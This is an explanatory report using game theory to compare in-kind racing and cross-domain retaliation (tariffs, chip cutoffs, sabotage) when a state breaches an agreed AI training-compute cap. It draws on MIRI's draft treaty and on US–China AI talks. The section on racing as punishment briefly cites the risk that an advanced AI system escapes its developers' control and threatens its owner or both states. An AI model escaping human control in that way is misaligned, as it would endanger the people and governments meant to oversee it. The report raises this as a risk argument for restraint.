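# In-kind and cross-domain retaliation for breaches of AI development limits

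## AI limits, breaches and the two ways to answer one

An AI limit is an agreed ceiling on AI development, such as a cap on the computation used to train one model. If two rival states accept a limit and one breaks it, the other can respond in two ways. It can give an in-kind answer by letting its own developers train larger models too. Or it can give a cross-domain answer by keeping its own AI programme under the ceiling and responding in another field, such as trade, finance, cyber operations or military force.

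Both responses carry risks for the state that uses them. Retaliating in kind may destroy a limit that the breach only weakened, and retaliating in another domain may spread a dispute about computing to trade or security, where the two states have other things to lose. No major powers have yet bound themselves to an AI limit, so there is no direct evidence of how either response would work. The evidence has to come from game theory, the study of deterrence, arms control, trade law, and draft agreements written by AI researchers.

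### What a limit would restrict

One of those drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until somebody knows how to build it safely.

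The draft's main ceiling applies to training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wants to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. A state could therefore breach the agreement by secretly training a model in the middle range, even if it never exceeded the upper limit.

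The ban is strict enough to make new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B illegal. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the first and about 5 × 10^24 for the second. They defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and that setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The parties could change the ceiling later.

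Compute is convenient to limit because it depends on hardware that inspectors can find. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them. Under the draft, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check what their owners do with them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

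Compute is only a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, a model trained at 10^24 FLOP some years from now could be much more capable than one trained at 10^24 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, and monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. A breach of the research rules would be much harder to answer proportionately. A run of 10^27 FLOP is ten times the size of a run of 10^26, but there is no comparable unit for forbidden research. The cases below all concern compute.

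### Where the US–China talks stand

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and events up to late November 2026 support that view. The United States and China are discussing AI, but not a ceiling on training. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that President Trump has said he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

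The United States and China do have a dialogue on AI and a plan for a hotline. They held the first round of the dialogue in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, when Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

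Neither announcement defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, and then agree on how serious an event must be before one side notifies the other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an early October commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), comes closer to the subject of breaches. Its list of likely topics for the next round included the grading of risks, the participation of more countries and the consequences for a side that fails to report an incident, but not a ceiling on compute.

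聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) gave 27 November as the date of that next round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a firm version of this understanding would restrict how armies use AI but not how AI is developed, so it is not an AI limit in the sense used here. The two leaders expect to meet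 again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the first AI dialogue, also handle trade, and the AI talks use the same channels as the trade talks. This arrangement encourages linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on conduct in another. If the AI talks ever produced a limit, the officials who learned of a breach would also be negotiating tariffs and export licences, and could use them to respond. A tariff dispute could also stall the AI talks, even if neither side had done anything wrong on AI.

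### States A and B

No real breach exists to examine, so the example here is hypothetical. States A and B agree not to carry out any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A then finds that B has completed a run of 10^27 FLOP.

The cap is a hundred times higher than the threshold in MIRI's ban, and B has exceeded it tenfold. Suppose B used 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The largest lawful run would then take about 29 days, and B's run about 290. B's engineers would have kept a very large data centre busy on one forbidden job for most of a year. Nobody does that by accident, and somebody in authority presumably knew.

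B has also finished its training run, so the model already exists and no answer from A can restore the situation before the run. A's answer might still change whether B trains another model or how much B benefits from this one.

Unless a variation changes this, A has kept the cap, is sure of what it found, and has about as much computing power as B. Real governments would rarely be in such a clear position. For instance, B could claim that its data centre had carried out ten separate legal runs of 10^26 FLOP. Ten such runs use exactly as many operations as one run of 10^27 FLOP, and their electricity use would look much the same from outside. A would need inspectors or informants to tell them apart. The term "breach" therefore covers both proven and suspected breaches here, and a government that responds to a suspected one also risks punishing a state that kept its word.

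### Which answers count as which

The simplest in-kind answer is for A to let its own developers train above 10^26 FLOP. If A then develops more capable AI as fast as it can, to keep up with B or overtake it, A is racing. In a cross-domain answer, A holds its developers to the cap and hurts B in another area, for example by raising tariffs on its goods or freezing its bank assets. An answer is in-kind if A loosens its own restraint on AI and cross-domain if it does not, regardless of how the measure affects B's AI programme.

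The question is most useful where ordinary language doesn't make clear whether an answer is in kind or cross-domain. Suppose that B buys its chips from A, and A stops selling. This is a cross-domain answer, because A's laboratories train nothing larger than they did before. The instrument is an export licence, and B may well reply in trade too. One could still reasonably call the measure an answer in kind, since it is aimed unusually directly at B's ability to repeat the breach. A similar dispute arose in November 2026, though it involved no AI limit. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, identified China's controls on rare earths and other minerals as a possible means of retaliation.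 Sabotaging the data centre where B trained the model would also be a cross-domain answer.

Partial relaxation is easier to classify. A might permit itself runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, or a single run of that size. Under an agreement with two lines, like MIRI's, it might stop asking for approval in the monitored band but still respect the ban above it. All of these are in-kind answers because A does something it had promised not to do. Unlike full withdrawal, they keep a number at which A stops, and B can compare that number with its own breach. This helps with legibility, which is how easily B can see that A's move is a response to the breach, is limited, and will end if the breach ends.

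Suspended inspections are the hardest case to classify. Suppose A turns B's inspectors away from its data centres but keeps its training runs below the cap of 10^26 FLOP. A has kept to the cap, but it owed B that access under the AI agreement, and the access was B's main reason to believe that A was complying. Without inspectors, B has to guess whether A is still complying, and a cautious government will guess that its rival is not. It seems best to treat suspension as a mild in-kind answer, since A has withdrawn part of its restraint and made a breach of its own easier to hide. Suspension can also hurt A, because if B bars A's inspectors in return, A loses a means of detecting B's next run of 10^27 FLOP.

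In-kind answers differ a good deal in how easily A can reverse them. Inspectors can return, although they may never learn what happened while they were away. A can announce a higher cap and withdraw it before any developer has used it. Neither A nor B can easily undo a finished model. A could also combine in-kind and cross-domain answers by raising its own cap and cutting off B's chips on the same day, but it would then run the risks of both.

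### Two tests for an answer

The first test is whether the answer limits escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity of the dispute or its spread to new fields. Every cross-domain answer moves the dispute into a new field as soon as A uses it, so failing such answers for that alone would be unfair. B's response matters more. B may accept the tariff and stop there, or it may respond with counter-retaliation in the same field or a third one. In-kind answers can also escalate within AI, as when A matches B's 10^27 FLOP, B goes to 10^28, and A follows.

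The second test is whether the limit survives, which depends more on the states' conduct than on the treaty's legal status. The limit has survived if both states are again training at or below 10^26, but not if both are training at 10^27 while the treaty stays in force. A and B could well agree on a new cap of 10^27 and keep to it. That would be a partial success at best, because they would still have a limit, but B would have shown that breaking a cap is a way to raise it.

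An answer to a breach can pass one test and fail the other. If A abandons the cap and both states train ever larger models while remaining on good terms, they avoid escalation outside AI, but neither limits its AI development. If A instead answers a breach by B with a cyberattack that wrecks B's data centre, B might go back under the cap but attack A's power grid. The limit would survive, but the quarrel would be far more dangerous. Which outcome is worse depends on why the two states wanted a limit. Scher and colleagues see the danger in the capability itself, whoever builds it, so on their view a friendly race would end in the same catastrophe as a hostile one. A government that valued the cap mainly as a way to keep peace with a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to consider the second outcome worse.

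## How the threat of an answer keeps a limit in force

If B expects A to respond to a forbidden training run, and expects the response to hurt, B may decide that the run isn't worth it. Economists study such threats with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. The method suits agreements between great powers because no court can force either of them to comply, so each complies only while it gains more from complying than from breaking the agreement.

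### The threat to race

This model divides time into periods, each as long as A needs to discover a breach and respond. In each period, both states choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the cap or exceed it. A state gets T if it breaches while the other keeps the cap, R if both keep it, P if both race, and S if it keeps the cap while the other breaches. The example uses invented values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Their order means that each state would most like to race alone but prefers mutual restraint to a race, partly because a race would endanger both.

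If the choice came only once, B would breach, because it would get 5 instead of 3 if A kept the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if A didn't. A would reason the same way, so both would get 1 when they could have had 3.

Repetition lets A make its later conduct depend on B's. The harshest in-kind response A can threaten is to race forever if B breaches even once. In *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) credit Friedman's 1971 work with introducing permanent punishment into the study of firms that jointly keep prices high.

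Whether the threat deters B depends on how much B cares about later periods. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight B puts on the next period compared with this one. A payoff of 3 next period is then worth 3δ today, and the same payoff a period later is worth 3δ². If B keeps the cap for ever, it gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it breaches, it gets T once and P in every later period. B therefore keeps the cap if

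R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. B gains 2 now by breaching and loses 2 in each later period, so it has to value all later periods together at least as much as the present one. At δ = 0.4 it doesn't, and the threat to race doesn't deter it.

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, defines δ as an ordinary discount factor multiplied by the probability that the game continues. A government that is patient about most things could therefore still have a low δ in AI if it expected someone to win the contest within a few years.

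A can also raise δ by responding faster. If B's δ is 0.4 over a year, it is √0.4, or about 0.63, over six months. If the gain from a breach builds up evenly over time, and A could find and answer breaches in six months instead of a year, the threat to race would be enough to deter B. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar argument without the numbers. Under an agreement with good verification, either side can abandon the limit as soon as it detects a breach, so the side in breach has little time to build a lead and less reason to try.

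A would carry out its threat in this game, because once B is racing, A gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it doesn't. The threat to race for ever is less credible, since both states would be losing 2 in every period and would have good reason to negotiate a return to the cap. If B foresees that negotiation, the threat deters it less. Limão acknowledges the problem and notes that punishments able to survive renegotiation are typically milder and so support less cooperation.

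### If one breach could settle the contest

The repeated game assumes that A can still punish B after a breach. This may be wrong for AI, where a state might hope that one secret advance would put it permanently ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development where this could happen. A leading and a lagging state make a single round of choices, and the threat works only if the wronged state finds the breach early enough to restart its own programme and restore the race.

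In Gan's baseline, each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race, while a state that breaches gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't answer in time. If A catches B in time with probability p, B can expect 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) from a breach. This falls to 2.5 when p is about 0.32, so A needs only about a one-in-three chance of catching B in time to remove B's incentive to breach. Inspectors can therefore be much less reliable than one might expect. But if B breached anyway at that detection rate, through misjudgement or bravado, it would succeed about two times in three.

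The time available for an answer also shrinks as a pause goes on. Gan assumes that both states' compute keeps growing while they hold their models back, so a state that cheats later makes faster progress. The lagging state needs 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts when the pause begins, but 5.74 months if it starts two years later. Inspectors then have to find breaches sooner, which costs more, and after month 18.9 the necessary inspection costs more than the states gain from restraint. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8.

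Gan concedes having no evidence to guide the values the model gives to survival and strategic control, so the dates illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. The breach also may not be decisive, because in the same calibration a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause and is behind when it restarts still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The argument therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it against its rival at once. In that case, a threat to hurt B several years later has little force, whichever field A retaliates in.

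### Adding trade to the threat

If there is time to answer a breach later, A can threaten more than a race. A and B probably cooperate in other fields, and A can make that cooperation depend on B keeping to the AI limit. The theory of such linkage began with companies. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under which firms that compete in several markets can collude more easily than firms that meet in only one, since a firm that undercuts its rival in one market may face a price war in all of them.

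Suppose A and B have a trade agreement with T = 4, R = 3 and P = 0. B gains only 1 by cheating on it, but loses 3 in every later period if the agreement ends. The trade agreement therefore holds by itself if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 0.25. If δ is 0.4, B would comply with the trade agreement but break the AI limit.

If A treats a breach of either agreement as the end of both, B may as well cheat on both at once, since it will lose both anyway. Limão makes this point about tariffs and environmental taxes. B's payoffs from the two agreements add up, so it gets 9 instead of 6 in the period of the breach and 1 instead of 6 in every later period. The condition becomes δ ≥ (9 − 6)/(9 − 1) = 0.375. At δ = 0.4, linkage keeps the AI limit in force, although the threat to race could not do so alone.

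A could also answer only in trade and keep its own developers under the cap. This purely cross-domain answer is a weak threat here. B would lose the 3 it gets from trade but keep getting 5 in AI, because A would still be restrained. B's total would fall only from 6 to 5.

| What B breaks, and what A ends in response | B's immediate gain | B's loss in each later period | Lowest δ that deters B |
|---|---|---|---|
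| AI cap; A ends AI restraint | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Trade agreement; A ends trade cooperation | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Both; A ends both | 3 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Both; A ends trade cooperation only | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Although the threat to race is better at preventing a breach in this example, the trade-only answer looks better once B has breached. If A promises to restore trade when B goes back under the cap, B gets 6 by returning and 5 by staying out, so it should return. If A races instead, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping alone, so the two can only get back to the cap by agreeing to stop together. The trade measure's advantage depends on trade being worth more to B than the breach, and on A being willing to accept a payoff of 0 in AI while it waits.

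### When linkage adds nothing

Linkage changes the outcome for the AI limit only if δ is between 0.375 and 0.5. Above that range the threat to race is enough by itself, and below it even the joint threat is too weak. The width of the range depends on how much the threat of ending trade deters B beyond what the trade agreement needs. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 2001), which applies the theory to treaties, calls this surplus "slack enforcing power". At δ = 0.4, the future losses from a trade breakdown are equivalent to B losing 2 today, and B would gain 1 by cheating on trade, so the surplus is 1. The threat to race falls about 0.67 short of what the AI limit needs, and the surplus from trade is large enough to cover that.

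Linking two identical agreements makes neither easier to sustain. If the trade agreement had the same payoffs as the AI limit, B would gain 4 by breaking both and lose 4 in each later period, and the threshold would still be 0.5. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, reports that Bernheim and Whinston called this their "irrelevance result". He contrasts it with an example in which the two markets differ. Collusion needs a δ of at least 0.5 in the first market and 0.707 in the second, where firms give the next period a weight of only δ². Linking the markets lowers the δ needed to collude in both to 0.618, so firms with a δ at least that high can collude in the second market without losing collusion in the first.

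A large volume of trade doesn't guarantee any slack either. Suppose B could find other customers and suppliers, so that a breakdown reduced its trade payoff from 3 to 2 instead of to 0. The trade agreement would then need δ ≥ 0.5 as well, and tying it to AI would achieve nothing.

Linkage also depends on which state is harder to hold to its word in each field. Eizenberg and colleagues estimated how much linkage could affect the prices of two companies that lead both the packaged hummus and the instant coffee markets in Israel, and found that the potential effect was small. Part of their explanation is that the companies didn't have advantages in different markets. Linkage works best when one firm is harder to hold to a high price in the first market and its rival is harder to hold in the second, because each firm's spare incentive to cooperate in one market can then offset its temptation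 to undercut in the other. If B is the harder state to hold to its word on both AI and trade, A's reliability can't make up for it.

The analysis so far has assumed that the payoffs from the two issues add up, which may not be true in practice. Spagnolo shows that linkage is more powerful when the issues are substitutes, meaning that success in one makes up for failure in the other. Losing both at once then hurts more than the sum of the separate losses. This might be true of a government that could bear an AI race while its economy was growing, or a trade war while it felt secure. If the issues are complements, breaking both agreements at once is especially profitable, although B could do that whether or not A had linked them.

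### What linkage can cost

At δ = 0.3, the trade agreement would hold on its own, because it needs only 0.25, but the AI limit would not. If A has linked the two, breaking both gives B an immediate gain of 3 and later losses worth about 2.1, so B breaks both, including the trade agreement it would otherwise have kept.

This is consistent with Limão's proof that linkage never leaves symmetric countries worse off, because governments in his model may answer a breach in either policy or both, and they choose the best agreement this allows. They could always go back to punishing each breach in its own field. The danger comes from making linkage compulsory, for instance through a treaty clause or a public promise that a government can't easily abandon. A would also have to know B's δ to tell whether it was in the useful range, and B has a strong incentive to exaggerate its patience.

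The joint threat is much weaker because B can break both agreements at once. If B could breach only the AI limit, it would gain 2 and lose 5 in each later period, and the joint threat would deter it at any δ above about 0.29. Spagnolo suggests that governments could delegate each issue to a separate agency, so that nobody could break every promise at once, and still punish a breach in all fields. The current US–China arrangement is closer to the opposite, since the same senior officials are in charge of trade and AI.

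The game above allows only full cooperation or none, but real agreements also allow degrees of cooperation. In Limão's model, governments choose how low to set tariffs and how high to set environmental taxes. When the two policies don't affect each other's value, linkage increases cooperation on the policy that is harder to enforce and reduces it on the other. He expects tariffs to be easier to enforce, since a country that refuses to cut its tariffs can be shut out of other countries' cuts, while everybody benefits from cleaner air. Linkage would then produce higher environmental taxes and somewhat higher tariffs.

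Higher tariffs can help because they leave a country less to gain by breaking the trade agreement, which reduces its total temptation to cheat. And when trade is completely free, the first small tariff does very little economic harm. By analogy, A and B might find that they could enforce a lower AI cap only if they accepted less open trade. Importers and consumers would pay for it and might oppose the bargain. But Limão also finds that linkage can increase cooperation on both issues if the two policies interact so that a country gains less from breaking both agreements at once than the sum of its gains from breaking each alone, or so that losing both harms it more than the sum of the harms from losing each alone. He expects this result to hold for other related issues besides tariffs and pollution, but A and B would benefit only if AI and trade interacted in that way.

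### False alarms

So far A has always known what B did. Suppose now that A notices every breach but also, with probability q in each period, mistakes lawful conduct for one. Permanent racing then eventually begins even if both states comply. Because restraint will end anyway, B gains less from it, and the condition for deterrence becomes (1 − q)δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With q = 0.1, deterring a breach of the AI limit requires δ ≥ 0.56 instead of 0.5. Thomas derives the same kind of condition for two firms that can't tell whether a rival undercut them or customers stayed away.

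Missed breaches do more harm. If A notices only half of B's breaches and still raises false alarms 10% of the time, the requirement rises to about 0.77. Deterrence depends on how much more likely B is to be punished if it cheats than if it doesn't, so an inspectorate that accuses everybody provides none.

Linkage makes each false alarm more damaging. Thomas gives the example of two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad shock that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a shock in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that both survive is still 9/16, but the chance of losing both rises to 7/16.

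For A and B, most errors would come from monitoring the AI agreement, because tariffs are public, while ten lawful training runs may look very much like one unlawful run. At δ = 0.4, if the false-alarm rate exceeds about 6% per period, B breaks both linked agreements, although the trade agreement would have held alone. At 5%, deterrence still works, but a false alarm ends both agreements after 20 periods on average. Very impatient governments might still accept that, because 20 periods is a long time to them.

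Thomas found a similar pattern when he linked a market that firms observe perfectly to one that they observe imperfectly. If the imperfectly observed market could already support some collusion, linking the two brought no benefit. If it couldn't, linkage was sometimes possible but less profitable than keeping the markets apart, because frequent shocks in the imperfectly observed market disrupted the other one. This is the strongest theoretical reason to be careful about tying trade to an AI limit that inspectors can't verify well.

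*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) gives a more optimistic result for players who meet in a large enough number of markets. It constructs a strategy that uses the whole pattern of noisy signals across markets and earns them more per market than they could get in a single one. Two governments may not have enough comparable agreements to use this strategy.

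### Shorter punishments

Permanent punishment is the strongest deterrent, but it also wastes the most if a mistake triggers it. A could instead threaten to race for a fixed number of periods before both states return to the cap. With perfect detection, a two-period race deters B if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62. A three-period race requires δ ≥ 0.54, close to the 0.5 required for a permanent one. A one-period race never deters B with these payoffs, because B gives less weight to a loss of 2 next period than to a gain of 2 now.

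For patient states that make mistakes, the shorter punishment is much better. Suppose δ = 0.9, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and A still notices every breach. Under permanent punishment, restraint lasts 10 periods on average and never returns. Under two-period punishment, restraint also lasts 10 periods on average, but it resumes after two periods of racing, so the limit is in force about 83% of the time. The average payoff, with later periods weighted by δ, is 2.7 instead of 2.05, and B still has no reason to cheat. Thomas argues that firms should punish apparent cheating no more than they must to prevent real cheating.

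But they do have to punish it. In Thomas's model nobody ever cheats and everybody knows this, yet the price wars still have to happen, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start secretly cutting its prices. A might similarly have to answer an alarm it privately thought was false, which would be hard to defend in public.

Tit-for-tat is milder in one respect, since each state copies what the other did in the previous period. To return to the cap after a breach, B has to accept one period in which it complies while A exceeds the cap. With the AI payoffs, this deters B if δ is at least 0.67. But a single false alarm can start a cycle of retaliation. A exceeds the cap in reply to a breach that never happened, B replies one period later, just as A is returning to compliance, and they go on taking turns. Their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0. The average of 2.5 doesn't look too bad,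 but one of the two states is training a forbidden model in every period. A second false alarm can lead both to exceed the cap at once, and each will then copy the other indefinitely. A could break the cycle by not responding to some apparent breaches, but this would weaken deterrence.

A fixed punishment avoids these echoes only if both sides know when it has begun. In Thomas's model they do, because a firm that makes no sales knows that its rival will also recognise this as the signal for a price war. AI inspections might not give both sides this knowledge. If only A has seen the suspicious electricity readings, B will see A exceed the cap for no apparent reason and may start a punishment of its own. A joint inspectorate that reported every alarm to both governments would prevent this misunderstanding, even if it made just as many mistakes about the training runs.

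## Racing as punishment and the danger to the state that does it

If A carries out a threat to race after B breaches the limits, it gives up the benefits of restraint. It may also suffer much greater harm, because it would be joining the activity that both states agreed to limit. If they agreed because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, A's racing would make that catastrophe more likely for itself as well as for B.

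If B breaches alone, it knows that A is still under the cap, so it can spend a few extra months testing one model before it trains the next. Once A starts racing, both have to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less about controlling AI by the time it reaches any given level of capability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that competition gives states a reason to move resources from control research to capability research. A system that escaped its developers' control could threaten both states, whichever had built it, much as a state that shoots down a satellite in retaliation leaves debris in orbits its own satellites use.

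### The price of matching

The payoffs are the same as before: T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for a mutual race and S = 0 for keeping the cap alone. B has breached and is still racing, so matching raises A's payoff in each period from S to P, a gain of 1. Suppose that A's entry into the race also adds a probability p, in each period, of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 100. The 5 and the 0 already include whatever risk B creates by racing alone. Matching then changes A's expected payoff by 1 − 100p, so A gains from it only if p is below 1%.

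At p = 2%, the expected loss is 2, and P falls from 1 to −1. B bears this loss too, so the lowest δ at which the threat of a permanent race deters B falls from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 + 1), or 0.33. But if B breaches anyway, A gets −1 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it. B can work out that A would rather drop it, so the added danger also makes the threat less credible.

The threat can deter B even if B isn't certain that A would match. Suppose B thinks that after a breach A will race for ever with probability m, and will otherwise stay under the cap. The threat deters B if mδ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). For a patient B with δ = 0.9, m has to be at least 56% if a second racer adds no risk, 37% if p = 2%, and 16% if p = 10%. So a threat that A probably wouldn't carry out can still deter B if the race would be dangerous enough. But if B breaches anyway, A must either harm itself by racing or show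 that it was bluffing. A would also find it hard to hide which it was likely to do. To win support for the limit at home, its leaders would probably have spent months telling people how dangerous an AI race was, and B would have heard them.

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does. With p above 1% it becomes a game of chicken, in which each state's worst outcome is that neither backs down. If A matches, B also gets −1, and would do better to go back under the cap even if A kept racing. A might therefore match for a period or two in the hope that B backs down. At p = 2% and δ = 0.9, one period of matching leaves A 1 worse off than waiting, while a lasting return to mutual restraint would be worth 27. But B can also hold out in the hope that A backs down first. If neither backed down, a 2% risk in each period would add up to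 a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over 20 periods.

The example is crude in other ways. It treats a catastrophe as one very bad period after which the game goes on, although human extinction would end it. It gives both states the same p, but deterrence depends on what B thinks A believes about the risk. It also assumes that the extra danger comes from having two racers. If the danger depended only on the capability of the world's most advanced system, A would add little to it by racing some way behind B, and p could be well under 1%.

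### Punishments that both states would rather drop

Even if p is zero, the earlier objection remains that A and B would soon negotiate their way out of a permanent race. *A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1998), builds this objection into its definition of a credible punishment. Each state must want to carry out its part, given what the others are doing, and there must be no other workable arrangement, such as forgiving the offender, that all of them would prefer. Economists call an agreement that also meets the second condition renegotiation-proof, and Barrett credits the version he uses to Farrell and Maskin (1989).

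At p = 0, a permanent race meets the individual condition but isn't renegotiation-proof, because both states could each get 3 instead of 1. When p is above 1%, it fails the individual condition too.

Barrett proposes a strategy called Getting-Even instead. A state complies with the agreement unless the other state has breached it more often. So if B breaches for one period, A exceeds the cap for one period while B stays under it, and then both comply. If B also exceeds the cap during that period, it must still stay under the cap for a later period while A exceeds it. If B had raced in secret for 20 periods before A found out, it would have to stay under the cap for 20 periods while A raced, whereas tit-for-tat would require only one.

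A has no reason to cancel this punishment, because it gets 5 while B does its penance and would get only 3 by forgiving. B gets 0 during the penance but accepts it as the quickest way back to 3. With these payoffs, Getting-Even deters B if δ is at least 0.67. It also avoids the danger of a second racer, since only one state exceeds the cap at a time. Its weak point is that B must do nothing while its rival trains a forbidden model, which a government that broke the cap out of fear of A might find impossible. If B refused, A would again have to choose between −1 and 0.

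Agreements with more members are harder to enforce, so a limit between two states is the easiest case. In one of Barrett's examples, each country gains 3 for every country that complies, including itself, and loses 4 by complying. With two members, full compliance gives each of them 2, while a state that punishes the other gets 3, so it prefers to punish. With three members, full compliance gives each of them 5, but the two punishers still get only 3 each, so they would rather forgive. Barrett finds that full cooperation among many countries is hardest to enforce where there is most to gain from it. This is a problem for a coalition like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would need many members and in which the institute thinks everything is at stake.

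Climate treaties have the same problem. If one country breaks its emissions limit, the others could burn more coal in reply, but that would warm their own climate too. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) explains that deterring a larger breach takes a larger punishment, which harms the punishers more and is therefore less credible. The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty spared the other countries this harm by leaving the offender to punish itself. Under the rules that Barrett describes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could insist on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again. The enforcement that Barrett thinks has worked relied on trade measures, which were credible because the states threatening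 them would lose little, or even gain, by carrying them out.

Matching an AI breach can be worse for the punisher than burning coal. A country that pollutes more saves money and suffers only part of the extra warming, so it gains even though all countries would be better off if none did it. If p is above 1%, however, A loses by matching an AI breach, even without counting what the two states could achieve together.

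### Would a well-informed government race at all?

These calculations assume that B is tempted to breach. Katzke and Futerman argue that a well-informed government wouldn't be, at least if the prize were artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. But they argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that saw this advantage coming would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability needed to outrun every rival would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the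 system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

If these dangers are great enough, a state does worse by racing alone than by joining in mutual restraint. The game is then a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, neither state gains by breaching first. They conclude that a treaty would need little enforcement, because the prospect of war might be enough to hold states back once their leaders understood the danger.

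This argument is about preventing breaches, and it helps A less once B has committed one. In a trust dilemma, a state whose rival is racing does better to race too, since its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. Katzke and Futerman rely on this when they explain that verification would work because neither state would cheat if the other would see it and follow. Their treaty therefore needs little formal enforcement, partly because both states expect a breach to be answered in kind.

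Under the same payoffs, A has a reason to wait if B might stop of its own accord. If A keeps the cap, it gets 10 if B returns to it and 0 if B doesn't. If A races, it gets 2 or 1 in those same cases. Keeping the cap is therefore better if the chance that B returns is above one in nine, but that threshold depends heavily on the 10. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis would hold even if states had only a mild preference for mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still be a stable outcome if it were worth 2.1 instead of 10, but A would have to be 91% sure that B would comply. Their claim that verification can be far from perfect therefore requires states to strongly prefer mutual restraint.

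If a race is as dangerous as they say, B's breach needs explaining. B may have raced because it wrongly believed that A was cheating. Racing in response would then confirm B's fears, and A would do better to open its data centres to B's inspectors. Or B may not think a race is so dangerous, in which case it isn't in a trust dilemma and won't return to the cap out of fear of a race. A might find it very hard to tell these two cases apart.

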